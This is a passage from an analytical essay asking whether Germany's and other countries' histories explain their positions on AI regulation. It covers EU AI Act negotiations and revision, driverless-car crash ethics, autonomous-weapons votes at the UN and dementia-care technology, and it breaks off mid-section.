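The outcome was a compromise between the two sides. According to the paper Henning published, the governments had proposed allowing real-time identification for 19 kinds of crime. The final list leaves out computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. The crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The police need permission from a judge or an independent authority, and in an emergency they must ask for it within 24 hours. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system.

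The Parliament got less of what it wanted on identifying people from recordings. The political deal seemed to restrict this to serious crimes, but Patrick Breyer's *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* reports that the limit disappeared while officials were finishing the text. The exception for biometric categorisation is open to interpretation. Early reports suggested that the Parliament had secured its ban, but Maggiore and colleagues read the final wording as leaving the police free to use such systems.

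France got the security exclusion it wanted, so the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. Maggiore and colleagues warn that governments could use this exclusion to watch climate protests. The word "exclusively" makes that harder, because a system that the police also use against ordinary crime is still covered by the Act. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer whom they interviewed, expects the exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. But that protection would depend largely on whether courts are willing to question a government that invokes national security.

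The provision on national law matters most for the memory explanation. The police may use real-time identification only if their own country passes a law that allows it, and each country may restrict both real-time and retrospective identification further than the Act does. On the day the European Parliament approved the Act, AlgorithmWatch's *Menschenrechte schützen* (2024) asked the Bundestag to set these stricter limits. German police bills have since moved in the other direction, towards matching suspects' faces with pictures from the internet (AlgorithmWatch, 2026).

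This freedom makes the negotiations a less conclusive test, because a government with strong memories of a secret police could accept a permissive EU law and forbid the technology at home. Meyer-Seitz had announced roughly this approach in March 2022. The prediction still fails for Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Latvia, because a government that intended to forbid real-time identification would have had little reason to ask for a longer list of crimes.

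### Terrorism, migration, parties and interior ministries

France suffered severe terrorist attacks in 2015 and 2016 and cited terrorist risk in its own proposal, so terrorism is the obvious explanation for its position. It does not explain other countries' positions well. Belgium suffered a major attack in 2016 but reportedly favoured a ban in 2021, while Estonia and Latvia had seen very little terrorism and wanted more exceptions.

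Migration explains some of the other positions. Greece, where many migrants first enter the EU, demanded that any ban exempt prisons and border zones. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Hungary and Italy, which also lie on major migration routes, all wanted more crimes on the list. But checking migrants at the border does not require a power to look for robbers in a city centre, so migration may have made these governments more favourable to the technology without being the reason they wanted to add crimes.

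The party in power seems a good explanation in Germany, where three parties with a record of defending civil liberties wrote the original promise. It became less convincing in 2025, when the Social Democrats and Christian Democrats negotiated a new coalition and both accepted retrospective matching with images from the internet, according to Humanistische Union's *Koalitionsverhandlungen*. Across the EU, governments of the right and the left asked for exceptions. The ambassador of Spain's Socialist-led government called predictive policing "an important tool", and Spain and the Netherlands were the only member states that admitted to using it.

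The influence of interior ministries explains governments' positions better than any of these factors. Every member state has an interior ministry that handles crime and border control and hears regularly from police forces that want new equipment. These ministries also tend to defend what the police already have, such as Spain's prediction software and Germany's searches of recorded images. This would explain why governments with such different histories made similar requests. However, the direct evidence is thin, because Germany is the only country where insiders have said which ministry was responsible.

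The influence of interior ministries also doesn't explain why a few governments were stricter, since those governments had interior ministries too. In *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, a master's thesis on France and Germany, Haziyev (2025) attributes Germany's caution to its federal structure, coordinated economy and public debate about ethics. The thesis attributes France's approach to a centralised state that wanted strategic independence. This explanation resembles Jasanoff's idea of political culture. It fits France and Germany, but Haziyev did not design it to explain the other 25 member states.

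A simpler possibility is that countries' positions depended on whether Green parties were in government. Greens were in government in Germany and Austria when those countries asked for stricter limits, and in Belgium when it reportedly supported a ban. In Austria they ran the ministries for justice and consumer protection, and Austria's statement objected on grounds of data protection and consumer law. But Greens also governed in Ireland, which opposed a complete ban on predictive policing. The memory of state surveillance may have influenced Germany's Greens in government, since they had called for the census boycott of 1987. But Belgium's Greens had no comparable dictatorship to remember, so a party's commitment to civil liberties may be enough to explain all three cases.

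## Did history predict how strictly governments wanted AI developers regulated?

The AI Act also regulates the companies that build general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In November 2023, Germany joined France and Italy in asking the EU to let these developers regulate themselves. That position is hard to reconcile with the claim that memory shapes technology law. If the German past had made Germans cautious about powerful technology in general, their government should have wanted binding rules for the most capable models.

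### The breakdown of November 2023

The Commission's 2021 draft contained no rules for general-purpose AI models. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, describe how the Council and the Parliament added them. The Council's presidency, which chairs its meetings and drafts its compromises, passes to a different government every six months. In the first half of 2022, the French presidency introduced some duties for general-purpose AI systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The Czech presidency then proposed applying all the high-risk duties to those systems. In June 2023, the Parliament went further and wanted duties for every foundation model, as people then called general-purpose models, whatever its risk.

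By late October 2023 the negotiators seemed ready to settle on two tiers of rules. On 5 November the Spanish presidency circulated a draft that would require every developer to document what its model could and could not do, and to show that it had complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in a public database, assess their systemic risks (large-scale harms that could spread through the many products built on one model) and undergo audits. The main open question was how to identify the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to decide within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself.

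A few days later, on 9 or 10 November (accounts differ), France and Germany told a technical meeting that they no longer wanted this approach. The Parliament's representatives left two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left he would have put the law's chance of passing at 10 per cent at most.

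On 18 November France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in a joint paper. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), they supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms". Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that developers would publish a data sheet for each model, with its intended uses and the results of bias tests. A European body would oversee the system and draw up guidelines. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) adds that the EU would introduce penalties only after systematic breaches of the code and an assessment of what had gone wrong. A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war".

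The three governments wanted the code to bind every developer, but a company that ignored it would have faced no penalty for some time, perhaps years. Their proposal was therefore much weaker than the Spanish draft.

### The final rules and Germany's consent

The Commission's compromise proposal of 19 November kept the two tiers but reduced the duties, and the deal of 8 December also has two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce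 any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The three governments got part of what they wanted. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with their duties, but those duties are legally binding, and the Commission can fine companies that break them.

Some people in Brussels feared that Germany would still help block the Act. A blocking minority in the Council needs at least four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half the population, so they needed only one more government.

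The German coalition disagreed about the law. Haziyev writes that the Free Democrats and some Greens stressed innovation and wanted fewer rules, while the Social Democrats prioritized fundamental rights and workers' protection. The Free Democrats kept pressing for looser requirements after the December deal. On 30 January 2024 the Free Democrat digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced that Germany would support the Act. Mangin, in *Artificial intelligence*, reports that Wissing called the result "an acceptable compromise" and said he had secured improvements for small and medium-sized companies. Three days later all 27 ambassadors approved the text.

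### Regulating uses or regulating technology

The three governments' stated reason was that the risks of AI lie in its uses. Wissing told Reuters, in a report carried by Euronews (2023), "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology". The economy ministry, led by a Green minister, took the same position. The argument has some merit, because one model can draft a birthday greeting and rank job applicants, and only the second use needs close supervision. But an employer who pays for access to a model cannot see how the developer trained it, and a flaw in the model can affect every product built on it. Rules on uses alone would leave the employer responsible for defects that only the developer is well placed to find.

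German legislators took nearly the opposite approach in the Embryo Protection Act, which bans procedures such as germline editing whatever their purpose. They also chose a criminal statute over the self-regulation that German doctors had proposed.

The two cases differ in ways that could justify different rules. For someone who regards an embryo as a human subject, destroying it for research is wrong whatever the purpose, whereas training a model doesn't require killing anyone. That objection doesn't cover germline editing, which aims to produce a living child. But nobody can fully test the safety of germline editing in advance, whereas a developer can test a model before releasing it. These are good reasons, but someone who knew nothing about German history could accept them. If they explain why Germany treated AI models more leniently, then a general caution learned from the Nazi past doesn't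 explain much.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Kohn and van Neerven attribute the change of position to pressure from national AI companies. France had Mistral, a start-up founded in 2023, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had just announced funding commitments of 500 million dollars. Both companies said that strict rules would disadvantage them against American and Chinese competitors. Cédric O, a former French minister for the digital economy who had become an adviser to Mistral, backed its case. Haziyev describes Aleph Alpha's ties to the German political establishment as strong.

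The timing supports this explanation, especially for France. In 2022 the French presidency of the EU Council drafted duties for general-purpose AI, but by November 2023 the French government opposed such rules. France's history had not changed in those 18 months, but the country had gained a company that hoped to compete with OpenAI. The 2022 text did not purely reflect French wishes, however, because a presidency has to write compromises for all the member governments. Germany's position changed in a similar way after it voted in December 2022 for a general approach that provided for duties on general-purpose AI.

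Industrial interest is a less obvious explanation for Germany than for France. Far more German companies use AI models than build them, and the users would have benefited from rules that made developers document and test their products. The German government therefore favoured a few developers over their many potential customers, perhaps because Aleph Alpha had better access to ministers or because politicians wanted a German alternative to American models. Industrial interest also does not explain Italy's position, since Italy had no developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha.

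### Haziyev's institutional explanation

In his thesis, Haziyev compares France and Germany throughout the negotiation of the AI Act. He combines several theories from political science, and four of their factors do most of the work:

- **State tradition.** French governments have long directed industries such as aerospace and nuclear energy. German governments have preferred to set general rules for competition and leave the results to companies.
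- **Federalism.** A French president can set a single policy from the centre. In Germany several ministries and the federal states share responsibility, so positions emerge slowly and tend to be cautious.
- **Type of capitalism.** Germany is a "coordinated market economy", in which companies, unions and industry associations settle matters such as training and technical standards together. France mixes free markets with state direction.
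- **Digital sovereignty.** France wants European companies that can compete worldwide and reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Germany's version is more defensive and focuses on protecting rights and its own market.

This account explains why Paris treated Mistral's prospects as a national interest and why Berlin took so long to decide. It might even explain why Germany proposed a code of conduct, since companies in a coordinated economy are used to writing standards together.

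Haziyev set out to explain why France and Germany differed, but on this issue they signed the same paper. Differences in state tradition, federalism and capitalism cannot by themselves explain an agreement. Haziyev argues that the two had different motives. France wanted to protect its future champions from any specific rules, while Germany was willing to accept rules aimed at the largest foreign models. That is plausible, but he relied on published documents and secondary literature, which are poor evidence of motives. With only two countries, he also cannot tell which of his factors mattered most.

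Haziyev traces Germany's emphasis on ethical AI to its history and to the Basic Law's guarantee of human dignity. This fits the coalition's promise to ban biometric recognition in public, but it makes Germany's position on AI models harder to understand, because a government guided by that tradition should have been more willing than France to bind developers by law. Historical memory adds to his account only if it explains why Germany was strict about biometric recognition and lenient about models. His other factors already explain the leniency reasonably well.

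### The 2026 revision

The EU began revising the Act before most of it applied, which gave governments another chance to say what they wanted. By autumn 2025 Germany had a new coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats under Friedrich Merz. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* describes the ten-page list of requests the government sent to Brussels. The government wanted to delay the rules for high-risk systems by a year and to stop relying mainly on computing power to decide which models pose systemic risk. It wanted some exemptions for the very smallest companies to cover all small and medium-sized ones, which would exempt 99 per cent of EU companies from many of the duties. It also wanted to abolish the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that some users of high-risk systems must carry out.

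The Commission proposed its own changes that November, in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* summarises the governments' written comments from February 2026. Only France wanted to abolish a duty to register systems that fall into a high-risk area but which the provider considers harmless. Most governments wanted to keep the duty, and it remained.

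The comments most relevant to the memory explanation concerned sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, but they give it little support. The Commission wanted to let companies process more of this data to find and correct bias in their systems. Poland, Austria, Portugal, Luxembourg and Latvia raised concerns about the safeguards, and Portugal wanted companies to consult a data protection authority every time. Only Sweden, which has had no modern dictatorship, supported the change without reservation. Three of the five countries that raised concerns (60 per cent) have had a dictatorship since 1945, close to the share among all member states (56 per cent).

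Product safety caused the biggest dispute. The Parliament wanted to exempt AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices from most of the high-risk rules, because other EU laws already covered these products. According to the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the presidency found no support in the Council for such a radical change. It offered several compromises, one of which would exempt only products covered by some of these laws, such as the one on machinery. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that talks broke down over the issue at the end of April.

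Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that Merz had meanwhile told German chief executives he would try to free industrial AI from a regulatory "straightjacket". Siemens also lobbied against what it called double regulation. On 7 May, the negotiators agreed that the high-risk rules would no longer apply directly to machinery but would still cover medical devices and toys. Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that the German government had hoped for more but decided to approve the deal. The European Parliament adopted the changes in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and they took effect on 27 July 2026.

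| Subject | Act of 2024 | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and border control | Rules apply from August 2026 | Rules apply from December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Rules apply from August 2027 | Rules apply from August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | High-risk rules apply directly | The Commission adds safeguards under machinery law |
| AI that makes sexual deepfakes of real people without consent, or child abuse images | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |
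| General-purpose models | Duties apply from August 2025 | Duties remain in force |

Observers disagree about how much this changed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels mainly gained time. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) see a real loss for people who work with machines. They give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a pedestrian and does not brake. The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into machinery law, and until then the protection is uncertain.

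Germany's requests are easy to explain without history, because it has the largest machinery industry in Europe and its manufacturers wanted to deal with one set of rules. But the duties on AI developers survived, although Germany had opposed such rules in 2023 and in 2025 wanted to change how they applied. The preferences of even a government as powerful as Germany's can therefore be a poor guide to the law it ends up with.

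### Does memory concern only the power of the state?

Defenders of the memory explanation can reply that the regulation of AI developers is the wrong test of it. The Gestapo and the Stasi were parts of a state, and Germans learned to fear an authority that watches people, sorts them and decides what happens to them. A company that trains a chatbot does none of this. On this view, the coalition was consistent when it promised to ban biometric recognition in public and then asked for self-regulation of AI models. The reply also fits the 1983 census ruling, which limited what officials could do with personal data.

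This is a fair reply to the charge that Germany contradicted itself. But if the German lesson concerns only state power, it cannot explain the Embryo Protection Act, which mainly restrains private clinics and researchers and is the best-known example of memory shaping technology policy. A defender could say that Germans learned two lessons, one about the state's power over people and another about using human life as a means. But then we would need to know in advance which lesson Germans will apply to a new technology, and we cannot determine that from their history.

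German history also offers reasons to distrust private power. The chemical company IG Farben built a factory beside Auschwitz and used prisoners as forced labour. After the war, the economists who shaped West German competition policy argued that powerful cartels had helped to undermine the Weimar Republic. Someone could easily have used these examples to argue for binding rules on the largest AI companies. The German public also distrusts companies as well as the state. In the 2019 survey on facial recognition, far fewer Germans accepted private companies managing the technology than accepted the central government managing it.

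The reply also limits the theory to surveillance and similar uses of state power, where its record is already poor. In the original negotiations, many governments of former dictatorships asked for more freedom for the police. Germany had been an exception, but its requests in 2025 make it a weaker one. The fundamental rights assessment it wanted to abolish applies mainly to public bodies and companies that provide public services, so it is one of the Act's checks on state power. Under the theory, Germany's memory of state abuse should have led it to defend the assessment. The change of government may explain part of this, although the Social Democrats belonged to both coalitions. Bracy does not list abolishing the assessment among the changes in the final deal. But the high-risk rules for police and border authorities now start 16 months later than planned, and Germany had asked for a 12-month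 delay.

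## Do national histories explain rules on machines that act without human control?

Autonomous machines act without a person approving each step. Driverless cars brake and swerve this way, and some weapons can find and attack a target. Because these machines can kill people, a country that remembers a murderous state has a more obvious reason to restrict them than chatbots. Germany also has a constitutional ruling on whether the state may kill innocent people to save others, and German experts later applied that ruling to driverless cars.

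### The hijacked plane

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He eventually landed, and turned out to be confused and acting alone. With this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, the German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act of 2005. It allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane if somebody meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. Six frequent flyers challenged the law in the constitutional court.

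The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the power to shoot down hijacked planes void for two reasons. First, the Basic Law did not let the federal government use military weapons against a domestic disaster. Second, shooting down a plane would violate the passengers' rights to life and dignity. Parliament may limit the right to life by statute, but only in ways that respect human dignity, and the state violates dignity when it treats a person as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked plane cannot leave or influence what happens to them. A government that kills them to save others treats them as objects, as the hijackers already have.

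The judges also answered several arguments for the law. They called the idea that passengers consent to the risk when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". To the argument that the passengers would die anyway, they replied that dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live. They added that no one on the ground could be sure the passengers were doomed, since pilots and cabin crew had testified that information from a hijacked plane would be vague. The state also has a duty to protect the people in the target building, but it may use only means that the constitution allows. The dignity objection does not apply if the hijackers are alone on the plane, because they have chosen to attack, and a state that holds them to the consequences still treats them as responsible people.

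The court's English version of the judgment never mentions the Nazi past and draws on it only through precedents. The judges took the principle that every human life has equal value from the 1975 abortion ruling, which had explained the right to life as a reaction to Nazi killing. They took the rule against treating people as objects from the 1969 decision that their predecessors had used in the census case. They could therefore apply a lesson from Nazi rule without having that history in mind. Poland's constitutional tribunal struck down a similar law in 2008, also on grounds of life and dignity. Poles remember the same crimes from the victims' side, so the ruling might support the memory explanation, but the Polish judges may just have found the German reasoning persuasive.

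### A crash on a hillside

In 2016 the German transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). Its chairman, Udo Di Fabio, was a former constitutional judge, although he had not sat on the aviation case. The other members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. In June 2017 the commission published 20 rules, which Dobrindt liked to call the world's first ethical guidelines for automated driving, according to the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*.

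The rules put human life before animals and property. In an unavoidable crash, the software may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It may not offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't.

Suppose a driverless car with one passenger comes round a bend on a hillside road and detects three children playing in its lane. It cannot stop in time. It can carry on and kill the children, go over the cliff and kill its passenger, or mount the verge and kill an elderly man walking there. The commission used this example without the elderly man.

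Under the court's reasoning, swerving into the man is closest to shooting down the plane, because he would die so that others could live. His claim is even stronger than the airline passengers', since he would have been safe if the car had stayed on the road. A statute that required the car to hit him would almost certainly be unconstitutional, and one that sent the passenger over the cliff probably would be too.

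The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving would protect the elderly man too. The software may not select him because he is old or weigh his death against three others, and he did nothing to create the risk. The choice between the passenger and the children is harder. The commission held that nobody has a duty to die for strangers, which protects the passenger, but its rule about people who create risks protects the children. It offered no formula for such a case and concluded that nobody can program a response to a true dilemma that is ethically beyond question. It wanted cars to drive cautiously enough to avoid such dilemmas, which here would have meant slowing down before the bend.

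The commission left some room for counting victims in advance. If nobody knows who will be in which position, a rule that minimises deaths lowers everyone's risk, much as compulsory vaccination does. Suppose the three children and the elderly man are each equally likely to end up in any of the four positions. Each then has a 3 in 4 chance of dying if the car stays in its lane, but only a 1 in 4 chance if it swerves, so all four would do well to choose swerving beforehand. The commission still refused to let a car kill one person to save several. Its members could not agree about cases where several people are already in danger and the car can only limit the number of deaths.

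Uncertainty about who the victims will be distinguishes cars from the hijacked plane less clearly than the commission thought. Parliament also passed the Aviation Security Act before anyone knew who would be on the plane, and a traveller could have reasoned that she was as likely to be in the targeted building as on the aircraft. The court still refused to infer consent from people who had bought a ticket, and it would hardly be more willing to infer it from a pedestrian.

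### Why Germany still allowed driverless cars

Germany still allowed automated cars on its roads. According to Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance* (2017), a first law on automated driving took effect on 21 June 2017, one day after the commission published its report. That law required a driver who could take over. In 2021 parliament allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if a person supervises them and can intervene remotely. Few countries had a comparable national law at the time. The 2021 law also forbids the software to weigh human lives by personal characteristics, which made the commission's best-known rule binding within four years.

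This rule's connection to the Nazi past is unusually easy to trace. It runs from the Basic Law through the rulings of 1975 and 2006 to a commission led by a former constitutional judge, and then to a statute. Public opinion is an unlikely source of the rule, because people around the world tended to spare the young in the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected millions of decisions about imaginary crashes. But the rule may have other sources, since the commission itself appealed to Kant and to humanism, and ordinary anti-discrimination law would produce much the same list of forbidden characteristics.

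The rule also required Germany to give up very little. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving acknowledged that no car could yet predict the results of an accident well enough to choose its victims. Manufacturers therefore lost nothing by agreeing not to choose them, and German carmakers got a law that let them develop and sell automated vehicles. The commission thought that society might have a duty to introduce the technology if it prevented enough harm. In 1990, by contrast, the possibility of medical benefits had not persuaded legislators to allow embryo research.

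Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it has no rule about victims like Germany's. Germany's past may therefore explain how driverless cars there must behave in a rare kind of crash, but not why Germany allowed them, since Britain allowed them too.

### Voting on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions on the subject by majority vote, but they are not binding.

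Austria introduced the first of these resolutions in 2023. According to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023), 164 states, including Germany and the United States, supported it in committee, while Israel abstained. Computer Weekly lists the five opponents as Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) reports that the full Assembly adopted it that December by 152 votes to 4. A second resolution won 166 votes in 2024, according to the United Nations.

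The 2025 resolution went further by asking the treaty's members to complete the elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 164 votes in favour and six against. The United States, Israel, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Burundi opposed it, and Poland was among the seven countries that abstained. Austria, France, Germany and Japan neither opposed it nor abstained. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* suggests that support remained at about this level in 2026.

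The treaty talks moved more slowly. In September 2026 the parties agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed opening negotiations on rules, but their proposal failed. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries at the November meeting agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Israel, Russia and the United States resisted even this, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

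| Country | Relevant past | Alliances and arms | Position on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Part of the Nazi state; defeat and occupation | Neutral; modest arms industry | Wants a binding treaty and proposed negotiations in 2026 |
| Germany | Dictatorship, defeat and occupation | NATO; large arms industry | Would ban weapons entirely outside human control and regulate others |
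| Japan | Defeat, occupation and nuclear attack | American ally; limited arms exports | Disclaims any plan for lethal weapons without human involvement; prefers rules based on existing law |
| France | German occupation | NATO; nuclear weapons; large arms industry | Rejects fully autonomous weapons but wants to keep partly autonomous ones |
| Israel | The Holocaust and repeated wars | Close American partner; major drone exporter | Considers existing law sufficient; opposed the 2025 resolution |
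| United States | No comparable defeat or occupation | Leads NATO; largest arms industry | Supported the 2023 resolution and opposed the 2025 one |

### Defeat, occupation and threat

Austria, Germany and Japan all lost the Second World War and lived under foreign occupation afterwards, but only Austria joined the proposal for negotiations. Austria is neutral, while Germany and Japan rely on the United States for their defence. Neutrality doesn't fully explain the difference, because Belgium, a NATO member, also joined. But none of the seven countries behind the proposal is a leading developer of AI weapons.

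A history of occupation does not predict countries' positions either. Nazi Germany occupied Belgium, France and Poland, but Belgium proposed negotiations, France did not, and Poland did not support the 2025 resolution. In 2022 France, Germany, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden jointly proposed outlawing weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulating the rest, although these countries had been on different sides of the Second World War or neutral in it.

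Fear for national survival fits Israel much better. A country that concluded from the Holocaust that Jews must be able to defend themselves has a clear reason to keep any weapon that might help. The same fear might also fit Poland, which faces Russia. But the United States voted with Israel in 2025 without any such history, and both countries are leading developers of military technology. According to the Associated Press, Russia and the United States want fewer restrictions on developing these weapons, and the same motive would explain Israel's votes. Israel's memory and its arms industry favour the same policy, so we cannot tell from its votes which mattered more.

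The American change of position is the clearest evidence against history as an explanation. The United States supported the first resolution under Joe Biden and opposed the third under Donald Trump, with the same national history behind both votes. Alliances also have limits as an explanation, since France, Germany and Japan did not join the United States in opposition. However, supporting a non-binding resolution required very little of them.

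Japan's record on nuclear weapons is a harder test. Japan is the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki are central to its public memory. In 2025 Mexico and others proposed a resolution demanding human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. Japan abstained in committee. Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* reports that Japan wanted to take account of the balance between AI's opportunities and its risks. Japan more likely abstained because it depends on American nuclear weapons for protection and the United States opposed the text. France and Israel also opposed it when the full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations. France and the United States had joined Britain in 2022 in promising to keep humans in control of decisions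 to launch nuclear weapons, so their opposition does not mean they want machines to make those decisions. But since the memory of Hiroshima did not lead Japan to vote for this resolution, we should expect weaker memories of older weapons to have little influence.

### What Germany meant by autonomous

A government that defines autonomous weapons narrowly can condemn them and still keep every weapon it wants. In *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race*, Bareis (2025) compared selected civil AI strategies and military position papers from China, France, Germany and the United States. He treats both as policy mixed with storytelling, in which governments promise public benefits while they pursue national advantage. He found that governments at the weapons talks could not agree on whether autonomous weapons already existed or were still science fiction.

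Germany contributed to this confusion in 2018, when it told other governments that a weapon must be able to learn and develop self-awareness to count as autonomous. No weapon had self-awareness, so a ban using this definition would not have restricted the German army. Bareis attributes such definitions partly to politicians' poor understanding of AI and partly to economic and strategic aims. He infers these motives from what governments wrote, which is weak evidence, but neither of his explanations requires historical memory. Germany's later proposal with France was more realistic, although "entirely outside human control" is still a narrow category. It excludes weapons that perform most tasks themselves but keep a person somewhere in the chain of command.

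The aviation judgment is also a weaker basis for a weapons ban than it first appears. The judges were considering military force outside war, and they accepted that the state may kill attackers. An enemy soldier is more like the hijackers than the passengers. Campaigners argue that a machine violates human dignity even when it kills a legitimate target, because it cannot understand what it is doing. That objection concerns how a person is killed, which the Federal Constitutional Court had no reason to consider. German politicians could still extend the principle to weapons, and the 2021 coalition agreement promised to work for an international ban on lethal weapons entirely outside human control. That was a policy choice, which the judgment did not require.

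### Watching over people with dementia

Israelis and Germans differ over genetics, so they might also differ over intelligent machines that look after people. *Cross-cultural perspectives on intelligent assistive technology in dementia care* tests this with interviews from July 2020 to January 2022, which asked 15 Israeli and 20 German experts about devices such as GPS trackers, fall detectors and robots. Some of the experts developed or studied the technology, while others ran services or represented patients, families or care workers.

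The two groups agreed about most things. Both thought the devices could help people stay in their own homes for longer and give relatives some peace of mind. Both worried about the price, unreliable equipment, and families who might watch a screen instead of visiting. They also agreed people with dementia should give consent if they still can. The Israelis were not especially keen on robots. One gerontologist said everyone they spoke to in Israel was shocked by the Japanese robots, because "there is no substitute" for human care.

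The main disagreement was about privacy. All the Germans and 11 of the 15 Israelis named the loss of privacy as a risk, but the Germans gave privacy the highest priority and the Israelis put safety first. An Israeli industrial designer said that phones already know everything about their owners and "we're done with this nonsense". The Israelis also pointed out that the people watching would usually be the patient's own children. Some proposed that people state in advance, while they can still decide, whether they would accept tracking.

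The Israelis were again the more permissive group on privacy, as they had been on genetics. The Germans interviewed were worried about insurers and other companies misusing data, so the Stasi is not an obvious explanation for their caution. Unlike the Israelis, they also worked under the GDPR. The researchers suggest that Israelis attach more importance to family and community, and that the Holocaust, wars and continuing insecurity may have contributed to this. Their interviews cannot separate these influences. The samples were small, and nobody from a professional association took part in Israel. German interviews also lasted 58 minutes on average, compared with 35 for Israeli ones, so the Germans had more time to raise concerns such as data security.

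Even in medicine, Germany is not always stricter than Israel. The researchers note that it is more permissive about passive euthanasia, which means letting a patient die by withholding or ending treatment. This is surprising after the Nazi "euthanasia" killings, but it makes more sense if the lesson drawn from them is that doctors must not override a patient's wishes. The same lesson would support asking people with dementia whether they want a tracker, which both groups of experts favoured.

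### The Ethics Council on humans and machines

In March 2023 the German Ethics Council published *Mensch und Maschine*, an opinion on AI in medicine, education, public debate and public administration. The Council wanted AI to expand what people can do and never to replace them. It argued that machines cannot act for reasons or bear moral responsibility, so people must remain answerable for decisions. It therefore welcomed software that helps doctors with diagnosis but rejected replacing doctors entirely, even where staff are scarce. It accepted that officials may use software in decisions such as those about welfare benefits or children at risk, but warned them against blindly following the software's recommendations. It also wanted the people affected to be able to challenge the decisions.

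These conclusions rest mainly on a philosophical account of human action, which people in any country could accept. The Israeli dementia experts came close to it when they insisted that technology must not replace human care. The Council deals with both embryos and computers, so it could easily carry a historical lesson into AI policy, but it cannot make law. The principle that machines must not replace people is also hard to derive from Nazi or East German rule, because both regimes relied on people to do their work. Driving is the only one of the three fields where the response to Nazi crimes can be traced through named rulings and a commission to the wording of a statute.

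## Do countries' fears about AI follow their histories?

A country's past could affect what its people and government fear about AI even where it has not affected the law. An older comparison of nuclear power in two countries suggests that fears of a technology can differ greatly between countries. The evidence on AI mostly suggests that fears do not follow national histories. Governments with very different pasts describe AI in similar terms, and Germans worry about it less than people in most other countries surveyed.

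### Nuclear power in the United States and South Korea

Jasanoff and Kim found in *Containing the Atom* that American officials saw nuclear power as a danger to contain, while South Korean officials saw it as "atoms for development".

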